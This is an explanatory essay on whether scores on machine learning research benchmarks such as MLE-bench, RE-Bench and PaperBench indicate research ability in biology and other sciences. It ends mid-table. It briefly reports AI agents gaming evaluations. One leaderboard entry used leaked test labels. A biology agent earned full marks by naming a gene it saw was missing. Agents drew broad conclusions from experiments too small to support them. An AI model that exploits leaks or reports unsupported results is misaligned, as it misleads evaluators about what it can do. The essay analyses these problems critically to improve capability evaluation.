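# Whether machine learning research benchmarks indicate scientific ability in other fields

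## What machine learning research benchmarks test

A machine learning research benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in which an AI agent builds, trains, improves or reproduces machine learning systems and receives a score for the result. AI companies and outside evaluators use these benchmarks to track how much AI research agents can do. Some also treat the scores as evidence of general research ability, including in fields where progress could be dangerous, such as biology. Does a high score in machine learning indicate how well the same agent would do science in other fields?

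An agent here is a language model that runs code and uses tools over many steps to complete a task. A model on its own only produces text, so developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes on earlier attempts and often sets a procedure to follow. Every score on these tests reflects both the model and the scaffold, and changing only the scaffold can double the score.

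Three influential benchmarks draw on different kinds of machine learning work. OpenAI built MLE-bench from data science competitions, including one on telling dog breeds apart, and PaperBench from published papers. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, built RE-Bench from research engineering problems. The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers describe their scores as a possible measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

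### One task from start to finish

The website Kaggle hosts data science competitions. A company or research group posts a dataset and a metric, entrants train models to predict values that the host has withheld, and a leaderboard ranks the predictions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into an offline test for agents.

One of the 75 competitions comes from chemistry. In 2019 CHAMPS, a research programme at four British universities, asked entrants to predict the scalar coupling constant, the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Chemists use it to work out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, but calculating it from quantum mechanics takes days or weeks per molecule.

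The agent starts with a folder containing a description of the task, a table of several million atom pairs, and files with the position of each atom in space. For each pair, the table lists the molecule's name, the two atoms, the type of coupling and the coupling constant. A second table lists more pairs without the constant. Kaggle often withholds the true answers for its test data even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually make a new test set from part of the original training data, by default a tenth of it, and hide those answers from the agent.

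The agent then writes code. No molecule appears in both tables, so the agent should also split its own data by molecule, training on some molecules and checking its predictions on the rest. If it split by atom pair, pairs from one molecule would end up in both the training and validation sets, and the validation error would be misleadingly low. The agent turns the coordinates into inputs such as the distance between the two atoms, trains a model, reads the validation error, changes something and trains again, for up to 24 hours.

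The metric averages a logarithmic error over the types of coupling:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log E_1 + \log E_2 + \dots + \log E_T}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of coupling types, and $E_1$ is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true constants over all pairs of the first type. $E_2$ and the rest are the same quantity for the other types. A lower score is better, and because of the logarithm, a 1% cut in the error on one type counts as much as a 1% cut on any other. The agent finishes by saving a file with two columns, an identifier and a prediction. A local server can confirm that the file has the right format but gives no score. The grading code computes the score, finds its place on the 2019 leaderboard and awards a medal if the place is high enough.

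Little of this work requires a chemist. An agent that knows some chemistry may build better inputs from the coordinates, but it never has to choose a molecule, question a measurement or consider what coupling constants are for. To check whether GPT-4o was relying on competitions it recognised, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions, which removed the explanation of magnetic resonance, quantum mechanics and drug design from the chemistry task. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This suggests that the scientific background made little difference, but the evidence is weak because the rewritten text still mentioned atoms and molecules and the average covers every kind of task.

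OpenVaccine, a task in the same collection, looks closer still to biology. Chan and colleagues place it among their 15 hardest competitions. It asks for predictions of how mRNA molecules degrade. mRNA folds into shapes whose unpaired stretches react with water and break, which limits a vaccine's shelf life. *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing* (Wayment-Steele, Kladwang and colleagues, 2022) describes how players of Eterna, an online RNA design game, devised the molecules, and how experiments on them produced the degradation data. Kaggle entrants received 2,400 labelled examples and did no lab work. An agent that wins a medal here has fitted a model to measurements that other people planned, made and cleaned. Biologists can use that skill, but the agent would go through the same steps to predict taxi fares, another task in the benchmark.

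### MLE-bench: medals against a human leaderboard

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, dropped those that Kaggle's community had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept tasks with a clear description, a metric that a local computer can calculate, and an answer that fits in a single table. They judged the complexity of the final 75 by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. They rated 22 as low (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

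The benchmark awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams entered the contest. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze, the top 20% at least silver and the top 10% gold. With 1,000 or more, the top 10% earn at least bronze and the top 5% at least silver, while gold goes to the top ten places plus one more for every 500 teams. For example, 3,330 teams entered a contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, so the top 16 earned gold. The benchmark's main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

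A medal therefore measures rank among the people who entered, which can differ greatly from how well anyone solved the problem. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists, for several of the competitions, the score of a submission that does nothing, the perfect score and the gold threshold. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the gold threshold is a log loss (a penalty for confident wrong guesses) of 0.984. Doing nothing scores 1.096 and a perfect submission scores 0, so gold is about a tenth of the way to perfect. In another competition, which uses a synthetic table of numbers, gold is 99.65% of the way.

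When the benchmark launched in October 2024, the best combination of model and scaffold was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, which earned a bronze medal or better in 16.9% of competitions. AIDE was made for Kaggle. It keeps a tree of candidate scripts and repeatedly drafts, debugs and improves the promising ones. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, 4.4% with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands and 0.8% with another, MLAB. Chan and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the general-purpose scaffolds often letting the model stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting it to improve its work until time ran out. When the best of eight attempts at each competition counted, o1-preview's rate with AIDE doubled to 34.1%. GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor (GPU) as with one or two.

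### RE-Bench: agents and experts on the same clock

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents in seven open-ended environments designed to be closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory, and compares them with people who worked under the same conditions. In one environment, the agent receives a script that trains a language model and has to make it run faster without changing what it does. Each environment has its own units, so METR rescales the results so that the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Scores can go above 1. On most of the tasks, the agent can also call a scoring function while it works to see its exact score.

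Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The comparison with agents uses the best of several attempts, so a total budget of 32 hours is split into separate shorter attempts rather than spent on continuous work. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

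In RE-Bench, agents lead at two hours and people lead at longer time budgets. This switch matters more for the question of transfer to other fields than the size of either lead. The two-hour budget rewards quick command of standard methods, and language models have seen a great many of those. Longer budgets reward learning from the attempt itself, and the agents of the time gained less from each extra hour than people did. The long-budget results are therefore better evidence of general research ability than the short-budget ones.

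### PaperBench: reproducing a paper against a rubric

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from scratch. The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. The agent may browse the web but not look at the original authors' code. It submits a folder of code with one script that runs everything, and the graders run that script on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to tell results the code produces from results typed in by hand.

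Each paper's grading rubric is a tree. The top requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, branches into narrower ones until each leaf is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Each leaf passes or fails, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so a branch with a failed leaf of weight 1 and a passed leaf of weight 3 would score 75%. Some leaves test only whether the right code exists, others whether it ran, and others whether the numbers match the paper, so a half-finished attempt can earn partial credit. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which the agent never sees.

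Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model does it instead. The model that Starace and colleagues chose costs about $66 per attempt. Measured against human graders, it reached an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 accounts for both missed and false passes, and 1 is perfect), which is decent but leaves room for error on any single leaf of the rubric.

When PaperBench launched, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. A second scaffold, which stopped models from quitting early, raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The o1 agent wrote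 a lot of code in the first hour and then barely improved, and the humans passed it after about a day, much as in RE-Bench.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Scores have risen fastest on MLE-bench. The first five rows below come from Chan and colleagues and from *mle bench*, the benchmark's public code repository, which keeps the official leaderboard. The last three come from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent that keeps a list of what is limiting performance and tests one hypothesis at a time.

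| Agent and model | Reported | Time per task | Attempts that earned a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 24 hours | 59.6% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| Disarray, several models | February 2026 | 24 hours | 77.8%, using leaked test labels |
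| AIBuildAI-2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent, same models | 2026 | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues ran their agent once per time budget, while the official leaderboard requires at least three runs. They describe the published results as context, because models, hardware and running times all differ. For the same reason, *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard. Still, these differences are far too small to explain the rise from 17% to about 70% in two years.

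MLE-bench's easy tasks are close to saturated, the point at which models score too high for the tasks to tell them apart. By February 2026, the leading entries without known leaks were winning medals on 80% of the 22 low-complexity tasks, against about 40% of the 15 hardest. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes another agent in the 70% range, reports that at least one of three runs earned a medal on 54 of the 75 tasks, and within four hours on 35 of them. Some room for improvement remains, but much of it is of poor quality. *MLE-World* (2026) points to a task on spotting cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1, so a submission scoring 0.99996 wins nothing. In that study's own task set, no submission ever earned a medal on nine tasks, so medal counts don't show progress on them. The choice of measure could also reverse a ranking, since one agent won twice as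 many golds as another but beat a smaller share of human entrants on average. Differences of a few points near the top of the MLE-bench table should carry little weight.

Leaked answers and memorized material also make scores harder to interpret. MLE-bench's repository lists tasks whose public files reveal the answers. In one, which asks agents to predict whether a request for free pizza will succeed, a single column allows perfect prediction. The maintainers say that task should be removed, but they have postponed repairs until a second version so that earlier scores stay comparable. Contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training, is harder to detect. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no link between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its score there, and no medal-winning code that closely matched a top public notebook. They also found that the base version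 of GPT-4 could recite rows of one well-known Kaggle dataset, and they did not guarantee that their findings would hold for later models. Winners' write-ups for these competitions have been public for years. Newer agents also search the web for methods, which the rules allow as long as they do not look up solutions to the competition itself. An agent that earns a medal by recalling a past winning method has shown retrieval more than research ability.

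It is harder to judge how difficult RE-Bench and PaperBench are today. Their launch figures come from o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that time, which are close to two years old. The figures show how hard the tests were at release, but they don't establish whether either test is still hard or has been exhausted. PostTrainBench, a newer test in the same family, does leave room for improvement. The agent has ten hours on one GPU to train a raw language model into something useful. The test covers 28 pairings of four models with seven target tests. In the results that Chen and colleagues collect, Anthropic's Fable 5 leads with 41.8, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2, while versions trained by the models' own developers score 51.1.

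### What the tests share

All of these tasks come with a stated goal. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research, unlike MLE-bench, may have no clear problem statement, and that working out the dataset and metric is part of the job. RE-Bench gives the agent a starting solution and a score to improve. PaperBench leaves more open, because the agent has to infer from the paper what matters, but the paper still states the result to aim for, and someone has already shown that it can be achieved.

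They also return scores quickly and at little expense, so an agent can make many attempts. On RE-Bench the scoring function usually gives the true score on request, and on MLE-bench the agent's own validation set gives a close estimate. Chen and colleagues report that MARS, a rival agent, typically evaluates more than 70 versions of its code per task on the harder Kaggle tasks. Pro² Agent needed about five, each a deliberate test of one idea, so the format allows brute-force search but does not require it. A failed run uses some computing time, and the agent can then restore a saved copy of its files. A full pass over MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours and one over PaperBench took about $8,000 in model fees, but the evaluator bears those expenses, and no single mistake by the agent adds much to them.

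None of the tasks involves a physical object. The agent works in a container, a sealed software environment on one machine, and submits a table of predictions or a folder of code. The software also varies little from task to task, which UniPat AI, the company behind *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), says is true of machine learning benchmarks in general. It built its own test around the specialist simulators used in physics, chemistry and other fields, and asked agents to reproduce papers from those fields. The best agent fully reproduced 14% of the tasks.

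## What it means for a score to indicate ability in another field

A machine learning score used as evidence of ability in biology or physics is a proxy, a measurement used in place of one that is harder to make. A proxy can support one conclusion and be useless for another, so its users first have to decide which conclusion they want to draw. Psychologists worked on this problem for decades with tests of intelligence and personality, and people who evaluate language models have adopted much of their vocabulary.

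### Kinds of validity

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a separate outcome that matters. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test in which a worker manipulates blocks. The score may predict something the employer cares about, even though he doesn't care about blocks. To check this, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome in the same people and calculates the correlation. The test doesn't have to resemble the job, so Kaggle tasks could in principle predict skill in biology without containing any biology.

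Content validity is the degree to which the tasks in a test are a fair sample of the domain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark made from its questions would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which such models struggle with. MLE-bench is a reasonable sample of Kaggle competitions but a poor sample of scientific work, because no task requires the agent to choose a question or handle a specimen.

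Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is needed when no single outcome defines that ability. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation is enough to judge it. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they also have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. That requires more evidence, such as whether the students' friends rate high scorers as tense and whether scores are unrelated to career aims. Cronbach and Meehl mention the "ability to plan experiments" as one thing a test might be said to measure, and general research ability is a similar construct.

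External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses developers who choose training settings by experimenting on small models and then apply them to a model many times larger. Even faultless small experiments can mislead, and running more of them cannot replace a test at the larger scale. By the same reasoning, showing that a skill transfers to chemistry requires a measurement in chemistry, however many machine learning tasks are tested.

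A test can lack construct validity even within its own field. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took 18 benchmark questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells, and edited the data files to remove or reverse the evidence for the right answer. In one run, after they deleted the gene that answered the question, the agent noticed it was missing but still named it as the only option left, and received full marks. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models scored 95% with the data and 83% without it. Just 41% of the time, they both answered correctly and responded properly when the evidence was removed or reversed. The benchmark's score therefore largely measured what the models already knew about genes, at least on these 18 questions.

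Many benchmark developers don't check for problems like this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Consistent results are not a substitute for evidence of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it targets.

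A broader conclusion from a benchmark score needs more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break the reasoning into steps, from the score to new data of the same kind, then to other benchmarks, then to the ability in general. The argument fails if any step does. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the measure of progress in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet is therefore better evidence of which models recognise images better than of how often a model will be right. A ranking is not enough to judge whether a model is dangerous, because safety thresholds concern what a model can do.

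### Four claims that "indicates" can make

The claim that a machine learning score indicates ability in another science can mean at least four things: that the two fields share a skill, that general model quality raises scores in both fields, that ability in AI research develops before ability in the other science, or that a model good at machine learning can build tools for the other science. Each needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

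The shared-component claim is that both fields use the same skill, such as testing a hypothesis or tracing a fault, so the machine learning score measures part of what the other science requires. The best evidence would come from changing the skill and measuring performance in both fields. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching school pupils for a test. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test measures something real, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor measure of intellectual ability. AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold that raised GPT-4o's medal rate, is a form of coaching. The claim would gain support if training or scaffolding that improves machine learning research also improved biology research, and did so more than it improved unrelated work. Gains limited to Kaggle would count against it.

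A correlation between two benchmarks is weaker evidence, because the tests may share a format instead of a skill. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Tests labelled "reasoning" agreed with tests labelled "knowledge" about as well as tests with the same label agreed with each other. In a regression on three types of format, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A machine learning benchmark and a computational biology benchmark could therefore agree for reasons largely unrelated to science if both have an agent write code that is scored automatically. A better check would measure the same biological skill in two formats and see whether the machine learning score correlates with both.

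Research skill also seems to include separate abilities within a single field. *Scientist World* (2026) tested models in ten AI research environments, both on improving an existing method and on inventing a new one, and treats these as related but distinct abilities. If a model can be much better at one than the other within AI research, it could also be much better at AI research than at bench chemistry.

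The common-cause claim is that general model quality raises both scores. A larger model trained on more and better data tends to improve at most things, so its machine learning and biology scores rise together even if the two fields share no special skill. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for this general quality using factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests with a few hidden variables. The data covered 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions to tests modelled on paid office work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests had in common, and a model's release date alone explained about half of the differences on that factor.

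This supports a common cause but also limits what a machine learning score can add. If general quality fully explains the relationship, an inexpensive test of general quality would predict ability in biology equally well. Psychologists call the information a test adds its incremental validity, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies the idea to tests of common sense by examining what they add to general indicators of capability. Someone who relies on a machine learning research benchmark should be able to show that it adds information too. In Zhu's data, several factors together predicted a withheld benchmark slightly better than one general index did, at least under the best-fitting statistical models, so general quality is probably not the only factor.

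The link through a common cause can also fail for a particular model. Developers can train a model specifically for machine learning tasks, which would raise that score without improving its ability in biology. König and colleagues cite evidence that newer models' training data increasingly reflects benchmark tasks, so part of the improvement over time may come from preparation for the tests. They also report that estimates of benchmark scores made from a small subset of the questions become unreliable for the most capable models. A proxy that works across the whole population of models may not work for the most capable ones, whose dangerous abilities matter most.

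The order claim is that ability in AI research appears before ability in other fields, so a model that lacks the first lacks the others as well. AI developers rely on versions of this claim in their safety policies, which a later section examines. There is some reason to expect this order. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that autonomous research is easier where a system gets quick and complete feedback when it is wrong, and machine learning experiments give that feedback far sooner than an attempt to synthesise a new material, which can take months.

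To support the order claim, an evaluator would need a record in which every model that reached a given level in the other science had already reached a given level in machine learning. One clear case of a model that can do biology research but fails the machine learning test would refute the claim as a strict rule. A correlation doesn't settle the claim either way. Two scores can correlate strongly while a few models that can do biology research still fail the machine learning test, and those are the models a safety evaluator needs to catch. The claim also depends on the pass mark for the machine learning test. If it is very low, nearly every model passes, so the claim is easy to defend but of little use.

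The causal-route claim is different because it concerns what a model's work leads to. A model that is good at machine learning could build predictors and design tools for other sciences, and biologists could use them even if the model knew little biology. Good evidence would be a tool that an agent built itself and that led to a result confirmed in laboratory experiments. Zhang and Li mention teams of agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments), which experiments then validated. Such a case would support the claim only if it showed that skill in machine learning made the difference, rather than knowledge of biology or the use of existing tools built by people.

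Tools that produce many predictions but few confirmed results would be evidence against the causal route. Bisht and colleagues point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time GNoME's developers published. That early count would rise as laboratories tried more, but it shows how far predictions can outpace laboratory confirmation.

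### A protein predictor and a Kaggle champion

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. It is not an agent and cannot write code, so it would score nothing on MLE-bench. AlphaFold is a clear counterexample to the order claim if "able in biology" covers any system that greatly advances biology, but not if it means being able to carry out research, because AlphaFold cannot do that. Bisht and colleagues note that people stated the problem fifty years earlier, chose the measure of success and worked out what the predictions meant for later research. A low score on a machine learning research benchmark can therefore be evidence that a model is not an autonomous researcher, but it leaves open whether the model is a powerful narrow tool, which can also matter to a safety evaluator.

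AlphaFold is also an example of the causal route, with human engineers in the role of the skilled machine learning researcher. The engineers had the advantage of an agreed measure of success, because structural biologists had run CASP, a public contest in protein-structure prediction, since 1994. Many problems in biology lack such a measure.

An excellent human Kaggle competitor who has never worked in a laboratory would do well on MLE-bench but could not grow a cell culture without training. They could analyse a biologist's data, as entrants to the mRNA degradation contest did, so the shared-component claim holds for data analysis but not for laboratory work. They might learn laboratory work quickly, but that is a prediction about an ability they don't yet have. Conversely, many good biologists have never trained a neural network and would fail the machine learning test, so the order claim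 is false for people.

The order claim could still be true of language models. People specialise, but developers train a general model on text from every field, so a model that wins Kaggle medals has usually been trained on a great deal of biology too. A model trained mainly on biological data could resemble the biologist who can't code, and would be the most likely source of a counterexample.

### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

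A rule-out is an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it fails a test. A rule-in is an argument that a model has an ability because it passes one. The same benchmark can support one kind of argument well and the other poorly, as a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose 10% of models are able to do research in some other science. Suppose also that 90% of the unable models score low on a machine learning test, and that 5% of the able ones do. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a low score is able:

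$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.005}{0.815} \approx 0.6\%$$

The low score reduces the probability from 10% to about 0.6%. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 hypothetical models, 100 of which have the ability, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Score | Able models with this score | Unable models with this score | Chance that such a model is able |
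|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of able and 90% of unable models score low | Low | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| 50% of able and 90% of unable models score low | Low | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 95% of able and 10% of unable models score high | High | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 95% of able and 80% of unable models score high (saturated test) | High | 95 | 720 | 12% |

Whether a low score can rule out an ability depends mostly on what share of able models fail the test. The order claim implies that this share is close to zero. If half of the able models fail, a model with a low score still has a 5.8% chance of having the ability, which may be far too high when the ability could cause mass harm. Able models can fail for ordinary reasons such as a poor scaffold, with which GPT-4o lost most of its medals on MLE-bench. The problem remains even when every model scores low. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a contest in which 160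 teams tried to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, and all of them did badly. That did not prove that life outcomes are unpredictable, because a small sample and missing information could also explain the failure.

How strongly a high score indicates ability in another field depends mostly on how many unable models pass. Even if only 10% of them pass, a high score raises the chance that a model is able from 10% to only about 50%, because unable models are much more common. Once the test is saturated and 80% of unable models pass, a high score raises the chance only to 12%. Leaked answers and training aimed at the benchmark weaken the evidence in the same way. Saturation has less effect on how well a low score indicates that a model is unable. Out of 1,000 models, 5 able and 180 unable ones would fail the saturated test, so a model that failed would have a 2.7% chance of being able.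 But few models would fail, and the test would reveal little about the rest.

The chance that a low-scoring model is able depends on the starting probability as well as the test. If half of all models were able, and everything else stayed as in the first row, a low score would leave a 5.3% chance that the model is able, almost nine times as high as in that row. A low score can therefore rule out ability convincingly for one generation of models and less convincingly for the next, even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

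To replace the invented percentages with real ones, an evaluator needs a group of models whose ability in the other science is known from an independent measure. That measure may also be faulty. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the outcome used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. The agents that Zhang and Li studied, for example, could pass most of a biology benchmark without opening the data.

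## Hypothesis testing and iteration as shared skills

The shared-component claim is most plausible when the shared skill is the research process itself. Researchers in any field make a conjecture, test it under controlled conditions, interpret the result and revise the conjecture. Machine learning research tasks require an agent to repeat these steps many times. The argument is that an agent that succeeds at these tasks has a general skill, which it could use in chemistry or biology once it knew enough about the field.

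Few people dispute that research is a loop of forming and testing hypotheses. Even Bisht and colleagues, who argue that current agents cannot do science on their own, begin with the physicist Richard Feynman's account of how people look for a new law. They guess it, compute what would follow and compare that with experiment. The psychologists Klahr and Dunbar (1988) gave a more exact account in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, describing discovery as a search through two spaces, possible hypotheses and possible experiments.

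In one study, students tried to work out what the RPT key did on a programmable toy vehicle called BigTrak. The key had to be followed by a number. Many students guessed that the vehicle would repeat its whole program, or its last instruction, that many times. In fact, it repeated its most recent instructions once, and the number set how many it repeated. Entering one instruction and then RPT 1 can't show which rule is right, because all three rules predict that the vehicle will carry out the instruction twice. Entering four different instructions and then RPT 2 would distinguish them. Designing that experiment takes a different ability from thinking of the right rule, and a student could run it and still misread the result.

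Hypothesis testing and iteration involve proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments that can distinguish between them, and deciding from the results whether to keep, change or drop a hypothesis. Klahr and Dunbar found that prior knowledge shaped which hypotheses people considered. This limits the argument for transfer, because machine learning tasks give an agent little practice in thinking of chemical hypotheses. The skills it could carry over are mostly choosing experiments and weighing results.

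### Raising a score and explaining why it rose

The weaker premise is that machine learning tasks exercise all three parts. Debugging does, because an agent whose code crashes has to guess the cause, test the guess, and read the new error message. It is a forgiving exercise, though, since a wrong guess usually shows up within minutes and the right one makes the error go away. But an agent can work on the larger task of raising the score without much hypothesis testing.

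Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked an agent to design a detector of distribution shift for models that make predictions from tables of data. Distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives, which can make its predictions unreliable. For example, if a hospital uses such a model on blood tests and then buys a new analyser that gives different readings, the detector should raise an alarm.

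An agent working by trial and error would write twenty candidate detectors, run them all on a collection of shifted tables and keep the best. If that detector caught 80% of the shifts, and the old one caught 60% with the same number of false alarms, the agent would have improved the metric by a wide margin without needing to know why the new detector works better.

An agent looking for an explanation would test what the winning detector responds to, even though these tests don't raise the score. The detector might be responding to readings outside the old range or to extra noise. The agent can build one set of tables with values moved to a new range and no extra noise, and another with extra noise but the same range. If the detector reacts only to the noisy tables, the agent can drop the explanation based on range and predict that the detector will miss an analyser that reads steadily but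 too high.

A benchmark that grades only the detector would give both agents the same score, and might give a higher one to an agent that spent its whole budget on new candidates. MLE-bench and RE-Bench also grade only the final result, so an agent can earn a medal in MLE-bench through a few deliberate tests or through brute-force search. In PaperBench, the hypotheses and experiments come from the paper the agent is replicating.

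Trial and error is still useful in other sciences. Raising the yield of a chemical reaction, for example, is also an optimisation problem, and an agent that searches well in machine learning might search well in chemistry if it could run enough experiments. But searching well is a narrower skill than the one that is claimed to transfer.

### Two research questions with no score to raise

Kirgis and colleagues studied what agents do when they aren't given a metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the detector, and the other was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers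 would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional money for GPUs. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. It handled the engineering, although Kirgis and colleagues had to repair one bug in the scaffold. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had wrongly predicted that the agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix.

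The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. Few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either, so the rejections alone prove little. The logs are more informative because they show which parts of the loop failed.

The agents' hypotheses were reasonable, and both authors said the hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The experiments were much worse. The agents tested their ideas on small, synthetic or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. In the detector run, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this leap "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Klahr and Dunbar's terms, the agent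 was willing to give up a hypothesis, but it did so after experiments that could not show whether the hypothesis was false.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review step never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither looked for a new approach, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

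Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It did better in that it found a real dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally, but it again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions, this time because it spent the $3,000 in just over two days. They also asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold using logs from earlier trial runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example. In all, three models relied on too little evidence, across two kinds of work.

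Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already solved the problems in their own way, but the AI reviewers, which had no solution of their own, found many of the same faults. The task also required a paper, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become fixed on an early idea.

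The result weakens the argument for transfer to other sciences, even though it comes from machine learning alone. Claude Opus 4.7, a close relative of the model in the main runs, won medals in most of its MLE-bench attempts with a specialised scaffold. If models can do that well on scored tasks and still fail on open questions in machine learning, their success is weak evidence of ability on open questions in biology.

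### How agents reason in other sciences

The argument's conclusion that success shows a general skill needs evidence from several fields. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains. Some tasks were workflows with a known procedure, such as training a machine learning model to predict the formation energies of materials. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution. To identify them, the agent added simulated reagents to a limited sample and watched for colours and precipitates.

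The table gives average scores on complete tasks for three models, all with a scaffold that simply lets the model call tools.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to predict formation energies | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Work out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
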